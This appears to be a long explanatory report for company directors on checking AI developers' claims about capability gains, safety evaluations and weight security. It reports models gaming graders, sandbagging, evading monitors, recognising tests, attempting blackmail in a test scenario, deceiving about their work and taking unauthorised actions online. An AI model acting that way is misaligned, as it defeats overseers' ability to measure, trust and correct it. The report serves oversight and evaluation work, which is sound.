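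Mythos 5.1 is a demanding comparison. Anthropic released the same underlying model as Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and as Mythos 5.1, without some of the safeguards. Opus 5.5 could therefore be a modest step from Mythos 5.1 but a much larger one for customers who were using Opus 5. A director should ask which model management is using as the comparison, who was allowed to use it, and for what.

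Small improvements also add up. If each of five successive models were 15% better than the one before on some measure, the fifth would be about twice as good as the model they started from. Directors who see only the latest comparison would miss the doubling, so they could ask for every new model to be compared with the same older one as well. Risk can change as well as capability. Anthropic judged that Sonnet 5 posed very low alignment risk, but more than earlier Sonnet models, even though it didn't advance the company's frontier.

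How much a new model seems to improve on the last one depends on the test. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did far better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. But The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra's launch score of 61 on the Intelligence Index, run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, was the same as Sol's. An executive could have quoted the index to make Astra sound like a modest step, or the benchmark to make it sound like a large one.

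### Why the same model scored 62.7% and 99.9%

A language model by itself only turns input into output. To play a game or use a computer, it needs a harness, the surrounding software that passes it information, gives it tools and determines how much of its earlier work it can access. A benchmark score therefore measures the model and harness together.

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much difference this can make. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals a model has to discover by playing, and the score depends on how many actions the model needs compared with people. In September 2026 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported results for two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal setup, and the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features to preserve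 the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compress long histories so that they still fit in its context window.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness: score (approximate cost) | Provider Adapter harness: score (approximate cost) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% ($26,000) | 98.6% ($17,000) |
| High | 54.8% ($41,000) | 99.9% ($19,000) |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,000) | 98.0% ($21,000) |
| None | 35.2% ($50,000) | 96.7% ($23,000) |

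The quoted scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, are the best results from each harness. Changing the harness made more difference than changing the reasoning effort. Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with reasoning effort set to none than in the Standard harness at maximum effort.

Both scores are correct. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies because every model plays under the same conditions, while the adapter is closer to what OpenAI's customers can use. Some coverage, including The Next Web's, mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, still an enormous jump from Sol's score. ARC Prize didn't accept either of Astra's scores as proof that it is AGI.

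For safety, the more dangerous mistake is to test a model in a weak harness and conclude that it can't do something. OpenAI investigated Sol's poor results in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game afresh each time, and it dropped the oldest moves once the history grew too long. Fixing both problems raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% without further training. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's results for Astra later showed that the same features made a large difference.

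Outsiders can improve a harness too. Claude Opus 5 had scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, but it completed all the levels in a harness that Nvidia wrote, according to The Next Web. So a model that a board approved in July might do things by October that nobody saw in testing, even though its weights haven't changed.

Directors can ask what software ran the model in the safety tests without knowing how to build it. They could also ask whether anyone, inside or outside the company, has got better results from the model with different software. If so, the board needs to know whether staff repeated the dangerous-capability tests with that software.

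### How far models move between board meetings

METR measures progress by the length of task a model can complete about half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimated that this length doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of about 1.7 between quarterly meetings and 8 between yearly reviews.

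METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could manage tasks of at least 16 hours. If that length doubles every four months, a board that heard this figure at one quarterly meeting should expect about 27 hours at the next and 128 hours, or more than three working weeks, a year after the first. These projections depend heavily on the doubling time, as the table shows.

| Doubling time | Growth between quarterly meetings | Growth between yearly reviews |
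|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2-fold | 16-fold |
| 4 months | 1.7-fold | 8-fold |
| 7 months | 1.3-fold | 3.3-fold |

The trend could slow down, and a model that handles tasks eight times as long isn't necessarily eight times as dangerous. METR also said 16 hours was near the limit of what it could measure without new tasks, so it is now harder to tell whether the trend is holding. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a company that reviews its safety framework once a year would end up applying it to models that can handle tasks more than three times as long as the models it was written for could.

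New models can also arrive faster than directors meet. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models in July, August to September, and September to October 2026. A board that met at the beginning of July and again in October could have had two or three of them to consider at once. Directors could ask for extra meetings triggered by events, such as the start of a major training run or a test score well above the staff's forecast.

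### "AI isn't speeding up our own research much"

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Five days later, in the system card for Opus 5.5, it said its internal measures did not show a sustained twofold acceleration attributable to AI. Both statements can be true, because the share of the work Claude leads is a different measure from how fast the models improve.

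Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI, a research nonprofit, that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (fully autonomous). Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that at AL4, the "leads" level, AI can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or AL4, and none was at AL5.

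Amdahl's law, a formula from computer science, shows why so much automation might produce a smaller speed-up. If AI makes a fraction p of the work s times as fast, the whole job becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times as fast. Suppose the 26% were a share of working time and AI made that part instantaneous. The other 74% would still take as long as before, so the whole job would be only 1.35 times as fast. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a case in which Claude wrote code so quickly that human review became the bottleneck.

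The AL3 work complicates this. Suppose AI made the 26% five times as fast and another 64%, done in collaboration, 1.5 times as fast. Overall, work would go about 1.7 times as fast. If the collaborative work went twice as fast instead, the overall speedup would be about 2.1 times, which is above Anthropic's threshold. A director who asked only about the 26% would miss the collaborative work, which in this example determines whether the threshold is crossed.

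Faster work also doesn't guarantee equally fast progress. Anthropic staff who used its most capable internal model told METR that they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. Yet METR estimated that the models were improving only about twice as fast. Some staff may have overestimated their gains, and some of the extra output may have done little to improve the next model.

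According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy defines a doubling as making one year of progress that would take two years at the baseline rate, which it distinguishes from doubling researchers' productivity. The policy's threshold also requires that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The threshold matters to a board because Anthropic's plans for tighter security and closer monitoring of its own AI development apply once it is reached.

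The September statement, "not twofold", could also describe a company that was already moving much faster than before. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. A director should ask for management's best estimate and the range around it, as well as which side of the threshold management thinks the company is on.

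On 10 November, seven weeks after the system card, Anthropic changed its answer and told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Five days earlier, METR had published its assessment that the pace of progress had roughly doubled. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports its best guess that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day as the assessment, found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold, although Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned against this.

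The September statement may still have been true. Anthropic had written about "sustained" acceleration in its existing data, and its policy lets it act on expectations as well. But Zinner reports that the company admitted to investors that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened. Benchmark trends reflect research finished months earlier. A director who heard in September that there was no twofold acceleration could have asked what management expected by the next meeting, and the answer might have been very different.

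The 26% figure needs checking too, because Claude did the rating. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records in July, including Slack messages, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then researched how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude model assigned the automation levels.

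Using a separate model doesn't make the rating independent, since both may share the same blind spots. Records also miss work that leaves little trace, such as a conversation in which two researchers decide which experiment to run, and people probably still do much of that. Directors could ask:

- whether people rated a sample of the same tasks without seeing Claude's ratings, and how often they agreed
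- whether another company's model gave similar results
- whether a five-minute task counts as much as one that takes a month

Management may have reasons to lean either way. A high figure could impress investors, while a low one could delay costly safeguards.

### What directors can learn in weeks, and what takes longer

A director with no technical background could probably learn to do the arithmetic above in an afternoon. Within a few weeks, someone who reads earlier system cards with a good teacher could learn what the training stages do, ask which harness produced a score, and distinguish a share of work from a rate of progress.

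An expert review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report suggests how far this would go. Anthropic had argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating its research, relying mainly on a survey of 16 staff. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found several problems that any careful reader of the survey could have spotted:

- On the most important question, the lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so a respondent who thought the risk was 1% and one who thought it was 45% would have ticked the same box.
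- Anthropic went back to the five people whose first answers implied more risk, but didn't do the same with those who had given the reassuring answer.
- One of those five never directly answered the question, and the report still said that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold.

METR's other objections depended more on research experience. Its controlled trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity had made it doubt that staff could judge the effect on their own work. It also noticed that ruling out full automation didn't rule out the danger, because progress could still accelerate enormously if AI carried out all the experiments and people only chose the direction. METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based that conclusion on outside evidence.

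Finding the fault in a test usually takes experience as well. OpenAI's staff discovered the problem with Sol's harness by reading the model's attempts at the games and noticing that it kept restarting its reasoning. A lay director could have asked whether the test matched the way customers use the model, but would have had trouble judging whether a confident answer was right.

In November, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were unsure how to fit it together. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post in which Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up research. The public can't see the redacted evidence, but Anthropic's directors could ask to. A director with research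 experience could then judge it independently, while one without could ask researchers from METR and Anthropic to explain to the board where they disagree.

Research experience doesn't guarantee good forecasts, however. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team hadn't expected substantial acceleration, and that Ryan Greenblatt, a prominent AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. If either had been advising a board in January, they would have sincerely told the directors that the claim about slow acceleration was probably right.

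## Testing claims that a model passed its safety evaluations

Before a release, management is likely to tell directors two reassuring things about the finished model. The first is that it is below the dangerous-capability threshold, so it can't do enough harm to need stronger safeguards. The second is that staff found no sign of misalignment, such as the model deceiving users or acting without permission. Both claims rest on staff looking for something and not finding it, so the strength of the evidence depends on how they looked.

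### When staff set the threshold

Safety frameworks describe thresholds, such as OpenAI's "High" level, in words. No test measures these directly, so staff have to decide which score on which test would count as reaching one. If they decide after seeing the results, they can usually find a reason why the model's score isn't high enough. They may do this honestly, because a test that looked convincing beforehand may look too easy once a model has passed it, and sometimes it really was.

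A director can ask when staff wrote down the pass mark and compare that date with the date of the first results. Staff may have good reasons to change the mark later, but the board should know those reasons and who agreed to the change.

Even a threshold fixed in advance leaves doubt about scores close to it. Suppose a company treats a model as dangerous if it can complete half the tasks of a certain kind, and the model completes 22 of the 50 tasks in the test. That is 44%, but with only 50 tasks, the model's true success rate could plausibly be from about 31% to 58%. The board then has to know whether the company treats such a result as safe or dangerous.

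In August 2026, OpenAI treated uncertainty about its Astra model as a reason for caution. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, and it paused internal activities that didn't meet stricter security requirements. Within a month it had confirmed that Astra met the threshold for critical capability. A company might describe the same evidence by saying "we don't believe the model crossed the threshold" and carry on as before.

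### How hard the testers tried

A model may score low on a dangerous-capability test only because the testers failed to draw out its full ability. A poor harness (the software that connects the model to the test) can lower a score, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3, and so can the way the testers word the question.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether records of past conversations came from tests or from real use. On two sets of test records, GPT-5.4 identified almost none as tests when asked about the motivation behind the conversation, but about nine in ten when asked where the conversation came from. A tester who had tried only the first question would have concluded that the model couldn't recognize tests.

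To find out the most a model can do, testers remove obstacles. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has developers switch off the filters that block dangerous cyber requests. In its cyber tests, it has given models access to the open internet, which a human attacker would also have.

The model might also deliberately underperform on evaluations, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model could do this without the company's monitors catching it. OpenAI found this only when testers told the model to evade the monitors, which is very different from a model hiding its abilities unprompted. Still, directors who hear that a model of this kind scored below a threshold should ask how staff ruled out sandbagging. One possible check is to train a copy of the model on the task, since a model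 that already had the skill should improve unusually fast.

### How many trials they ran

Claims about misalignment often rest on trials in which nothing went wrong. If a model misbehaves in a fraction p of sessions, the chance of seeing no misbehavior in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly look for the value of p that makes this chance 5%, which is about 3/n. For 300 clean trials, that is a misbehavior rate of about 1%.

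A tester who saw no failures in 300 trials can say with 95% confidence only that the model fails in fewer than about one session in 100. At that rate, a million sessions would include 10,000 failures. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but 300 trials aren't enough to show that.

| Trials with no failure | Highest rate still plausible (95% confidence) | Failures that rate would cause in a million sessions |
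|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

The number of trials needed depends on how serious the harm would be. A company might accept a 1% chance that a model gives a rude answer, but it could hardly accept a 1% chance that an agent with access to its servers attacks someone. The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Testers learn much less from 300 small variations on one invented scenario than from 300 different tasks.

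Even when an evaluation finds failures, how often they occur is still uncertain. AISI's *Incident Report* (August 2026) describes a cyber evaluation in which AI agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organizations on the live internet. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented online identities to pressure the maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs.

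Ten in 122 is 8%, with a 95% range of about 4.5% to 14%. But this is an average across the seven models AISI tested, which differed widely. The ranges below use Wilson's method, a standard formula for small samples.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11% to 35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5% to 15% |
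| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0% to 8% |
| All seven | 122 | 10 | 8% | 4.5% to 14% |

An executive whose model was one of the other five could truthfully tell the board that it had no failures in those tests. But if AISI divided the 44 runs evenly, each model had about nine, and a model that fails nearly 30% of the time could still get through nine runs without failing.

The true uncertainty is larger than the table suggests, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. In a number of runs, AISI also set up the task wrongly, so the agent believed it couldn't succeed without going beyond the task's limits. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behavior is in other conditions. The figures are therefore useful for comparing models in one unusually permissive test, but they don't show how often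 customers would see attacks.

Large tests can be hard to interpret too. OpenAI reported that in a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behavior as Sol. That sample is big enough to detect fairly rare behavior, but directors can't learn from "half as many" how many flags there were. If customers give Astra twice as much work as Sol, half the rate produces the same number of incidents.

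### Who scored the results

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to apply its measure of task length to GPT-5.6 Sol. METR fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the length of the task, then reports the length at which that chance is 50%.

Sol cheated often, more than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In some tasks it hid code in its early submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR chose to score these attempts.

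| How METR counted the cheating | Estimated task length | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out altogether | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. If task length doubles every four months, that difference equals about a year and a half of progress. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an older model.

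Each rule has a flaw. Counting every cheating attempt as a failure may understate the model's ability, because it might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do, although finding a way around a grader is a skill that matters for cybersecurity. Leaving the attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest tasks, which were already scarce. In January, METR (2026) had counted only 31 tasks of eight hours or more among its 228.

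METR didn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion may well be right, but a director who heard nothing else would probably assume that METR had measured Sol against the threshold. A director with no technical knowledge could have revealed the problem by asking, "What would the result be under the other scoring rule?"

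The cheating is also evidence about whether Sol was aligned. Scoring it as a failure lowers the model's measured ability and makes the model look safer in the capability report, so directors need to check that the alignment report includes the same incidents.

### Whether the model could tell it was a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. It matters most for claims about misalignment, since a model that behaves well because it recognizes a test may behave differently with customers.

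By 2025 developers and outside testers regularly saw models reason about being tested. Li and colleagues cite Apollo Research's finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being evaluated in up to a third of runs in some tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's finding that the share of cases in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it was being tested rose from 20% to 80% during training.

Li and colleagues measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real conversations. The score is the chance that a model rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each of the three commercial families did best. But the models were asked whether they were seeing a test, so the scores don't show whether they would have noticed unprompted.

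A model can recognize a test without mentioning it, which matters when a board looks at trends. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) reports AISI's finding that, when asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.5 recognized 12.5% of evaluations and its successor, Opus 4.6, recognized 45.5%. It also reports that the rate at which the model mentioned evaluation spontaneously fell from 11.0% to 2.3% over the same two releases. A director who saw only the spontaneous mentions would think the problem had nearly gone away, even though the model had become much better at recognizing tests.

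How much models change their behavior when they know they are being tested is less clear. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, found that telling models a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced bias in almost all of them. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that when reasoning models say they are being tested, their behavior changes little. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models very rarely mentioned tests, although it considers it likely that they were aware of them without saying so. So a model's awareness of a test doesn't prove that it behaved well because of the test, but testers can't assume that it would behave the same way outside the test.

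*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment of a frontier model because the model frequently said it was being tested. Directors should ask whether any outside tester has declined to reach a conclusion about their company's model, because a summary that lists only conclusions would leave that out.

### Whether outsiders repeated the tests

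Outside testers don't always agree with the developer. OpenAI wrote on 3 September that Astra was better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. Later that month, Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reported that AISI had found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks (tampering with software that other people rely on) in simulated tests.

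Both findings could be correct. A model might overstep less often in ordinary coding work and still be more dangerous when it is given a hacking task and a shortcut is available. A board that had only OpenAI's comparison would have missed the second possibility, so directors could ask management for the outside result that disagrees most with its own.

Outside testing can also be less independent than it looks. METR evaluated Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its post. METR says it didn't change any conclusions because of this review, which it understood to be about confidential information. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on nonpublic information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Unlike the public, directors can ask METR directly what it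 thinks.

### What researchers can see inside a model

Most of these tests examine only what a model writes or does. Interpretability researchers try to read its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Directors may hear about three kinds of evidence from this work.

A **probe** is a simple program trained to detect one thing in a model's activations. To detect evaluation awareness, researchers might collect activations from prompts that say "you are talking to a real user" and prompts that say the opposite, then train the probe to tell them apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* used a similar method on six models, and probes could distinguish tests from real use in all of them. A successful probe shows that the model's activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

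A **feature** is a pattern of activity inside a model that researchers have matched to a concept, such as "fake". They can find features without deciding beforehand what to look for. They can also suppress a feature, and if the model then behaves differently, that is much better evidence that the concept affects its behavior than the match alone.

In an **audit**, investigators use every tool they have to look for a hidden problem. Researchers test auditors by planting a problem in a model and asking them to find it without telling them what it is.

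In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit flaws in the automated graders used in its training, such as an invented preference for chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model. The three with access to its weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not. The successful teams searched the training data and tried clever prompts as well as reading the model's internal activations, so the exercise is better evidence for the value of access than for the value of interpretability alone.

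Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (July 2026) describes a more direct way to read features. For each word in a model's vocabulary, the method finds the activity pattern that makes the model more likely to say that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at any moment, including words the model never writes. Researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and the list included "spider" before Claude answered "8". When they replaced the "spider" pattern with the one for "ant", Claude answered "6".

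The researchers also used the method on a safety test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the assistant down. Patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before the model had written anything. According to the full paper, the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs, but did so in 13 of 180 after the researchers suppressed the patterns related to tests and fiction.

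By the arithmetic above, 180 clean runs would suggest a blackmail rate below 1.7%. With the patterns suppressed, the rate was 7%. More clean runs of the original test would have lowered the apparent limit, moving it further from 7%. Suppressing the patterns may have affected the model in other ways, and the model still refused on ethical grounds in the great majority of the altered runs. But the experiment clearly illustrates how a clean result can depend on a model recognizing the test.

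### Why finding nothing is weak evidence

Anthropic calls its method imperfect. It can identify only concepts that match a single word or word fragment, and the patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work on language models at Google DeepMind, reproduced some of the findings on another model. That supports the method but doesn't show how often it misses something.

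Donnelly and colleagues tested whether interpretability tools can detect evaluation awareness. They trained an open model to add the symbol § to its answer whenever it took a prompt for a test, and not to mention tests in its reasoning. They then checked whether the tools could predict the symbol from the model's activations. They tried ten probes, 22 ways of using Anthropic's method, and a separate model trained to answer questions about activations. None was reliable.

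The symbol was an imperfect guide to what the model recognized. It appeared in nearly all answers to a standard multiple-choice exam but in only 5% of responses to a well-known set of harmful requests used for safety testing. The tools may therefore do better than this experiment suggests. However, Donnelly and colleagues argue that the task they set was fairly easy.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tested audits on a larger scale. The researchers planted one of 14 behaviors, such as excessive flattery or secret loyalty to a country, in each of 56 models and trained the models not to confess. An AI agent then investigated each model and could make ten guesses. It found the behavior in 35.5% of runs using ordinary conversation alone, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which generated many varied prompts. Tools that read the models' internal activations helped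 on the easier models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

Suppose a board thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a hidden problem, and an audit would find the problem 58% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the audit finds nothing, the chance of a problem falls to about 9.5%. With the 35.5% success rate, it falls only to about 14%. In either case, the board should be somewhat reassured but not certain.

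Success rates for a frontier model could be quite different. The agent in AuditBench ran on a small Claude model, and a team of experts with weeks to investigate would probably find more. But researchers had planted the problems, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether success with planted behaviors carries over to those that arise naturally.

METR was reassured that Sol's cheating and concealment were so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It wrote that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection.

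Astra, Sol's successor, received fewer flags for misbehavior. OpenAI also found that it was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. OpenAI attributes the drop in flags to better alignment and describes several training improvements that would account for it. Most of its evidence that Astra can evade monitors comes from tests that instructed the model to do so. METR's worry could still be correct, though, and METR says outside testers can't settle the question in an ordinary evaluation before release because they would need deep access to the company's internal systems. A board can demand such access, and it needs someone who knows how to use it.

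### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

Tests that find a problem can stop a release. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, in October. According to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026), the model had been more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests, sometimes failing to disclose accurately what it had done. It also tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorized without checking with them.

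Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authority and reporting its work. Mint reports that the new model was less likely to give up on difficult tasks, and OpenAI had to choose between making it more persistent and preventing unauthorized behavior. A persistent agent is worth more to customers, so management has a commercial reason to favor persistence, which makes this kind of misalignment more likely.

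Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had presented GPT-6 Astra as a significant step forward in alignment. Its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was worse in some of the same respects, so a board can't assume that a good result for one version holds for the next, even when their names are nearly the same. The problems also had little to do with dangerous-capability thresholds, so a director who asked only whether the new model had crossed one could have missed the reason for not releasing it.

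The public knows little about the standard itself. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* says the model did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, but that the original report didn't name the evaluations. Directors could ask whether staff set the standard before they saw the results, and how close the model came to meeting it. They should also ask what standard applies to models used inside the company. Jain said the standard is particularly high for models that OpenAI releases to users, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July during internal testing.

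### Which questions need a specialist

Any director can ask how staff ran the tests, but judging whether the tests were good enough usually takes someone who has designed or run such tests.

| Subject | Questions any director can ask | What a specialist would judge |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | When did staff write down the pass mark, and have they changed it? | Whether the test measures the danger described in the safety framework |
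| Elicitation | What could an attacker with more time or better software try that the testers didn't? | Whether the prompts and software were strong enough, and whether the model held back |
| Trials | How many were there, how many failed, and what failure rate is still plausible? | Whether the trials were independent and similar to real use |
| Scoring | Who scored the results, and would another reasonable rule change the conclusion? | Whether the transcripts support the scores |
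| Evaluation awareness | How often did the model mention a test, and how often did it recognize one when asked? | Whether it behaved differently when researchers suppressed that recognition |
| Outside testing | Did any outsider disagree or decline to reach a conclusion? | Whether conflicting results measured the same thing |
| Interpretability | How often have these methods found a problem that someone planted? | Whether a probe or feature means what staff say it means |

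The specialists don't all have to be AI researchers. A statistician who has worked on drug trials could judge the number of trials, the independence of the runs and the timing of the pass mark, probably better than many machine-learning experts. The same may be true of Christopher Stubbs, the physicist on Anthropic's trust. Elicitation and interpretability are harder for such people to judge, because someone who hasn't worked with language models is unlikely to know what a stronger attempt would look like.

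## Testing claims that models are secured and contained: information security and national-security experience

Safety tests are of limited use if the model can be stolen or can escape. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model without the safeguards the board relied on when it approved a release, and an agent that escapes a test environment can do damage before directors see any results. Management may tell directors that the model weights are protected and the test environments are isolated. To check either claim, directors first have to ask what kind of attacker, or what kind of model, the protection would stop.

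### RAND's five security levels

The usual reference on this subject is *Securing AI Model Weights*, which RAND (2024) based largely on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. The report lists 38 ways to steal weights, including exploiting software flaws, bribing staff, getting a spy hired and breaking in with weapons. It sorts attackers into five groups by resources and skill, and defines the level of security that would probably stop each group.

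| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Access logs, multifactor authentication, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees and other insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, attack exercises by an elite outside team, two independent layers of security |
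| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Limits on outgoing data built into the hardware, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a completely isolated network except in production use, eight independent layers |

The same country can appear in both of the last two groups. RAND describes SL4 attackers as able to mount such operations more than 100 times a year, while even the most capable states run only a handful of top-priority ones. A company choosing its security level therefore has to judge how badly a country such as China wants a particular model, not just whether it would try to steal it, and that judgment may change with each release.

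RAND's experts scored how likely a single operation was to succeed, but a company may face many. If each attempt had a 5% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of 20 would succeed is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Spending heavily on one kind of defense also doesn't close the gaps in another. Excellent software security won't stop an employee who takes a bribe, or protect a forgotten second copy of the weights on a less secure system.

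The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require, but disagreed about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably require help from the national-security community. Researchers have since written a first version of an *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but much work remains before a data center could meet it.

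### Which attackers the companies leave out

Anthropic has published the most detail about its protections. Its *Activating ASL-3 protections* describes more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorize access to the weights. Most of them target "sophisticated non-state actors". The policy also covered state programs, but only those using broad, untargeted techniques.

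In May 2025, the month it activated this standard, Anthropic changed a footnote about which insiders the standard covers. The policy had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state, but the new version excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders, according to Anthropic's change log (2026). RAND's SL3 should stop insiders generally, whereas Anthropic promised only to reduce "basic insider risk" under ASL-3. A director who knew RAND's scale could easily confuse the two.

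Outsiders also dispute whether Anthropic meets its own standard. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* says that implementing ASL-3 proved feasible, but a LessWrong post, *Anthropic is probably not meeting its RSP security*, argues that the company was probably falling short. Directors could settle part of this dispute by asking who counts as an insider, and whether that includes cloud-company staff with physical access to the machines.

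By August 2026 Anthropic had acknowledged that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or state hackers using advanced methods, and said it didn't believe any leading developer had reached the required level. On 4 December the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments put both Anthropic and OpenAI at or just below RAND's third security level (SL-3). The report relied on two unnamed people, and Reuters couldn't verify it independently, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Brianna Rosen, who used to work for the National Security Council and has closely examined both companies' security, said on the record that neither was "even fully at Rand SL-3" (Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*).

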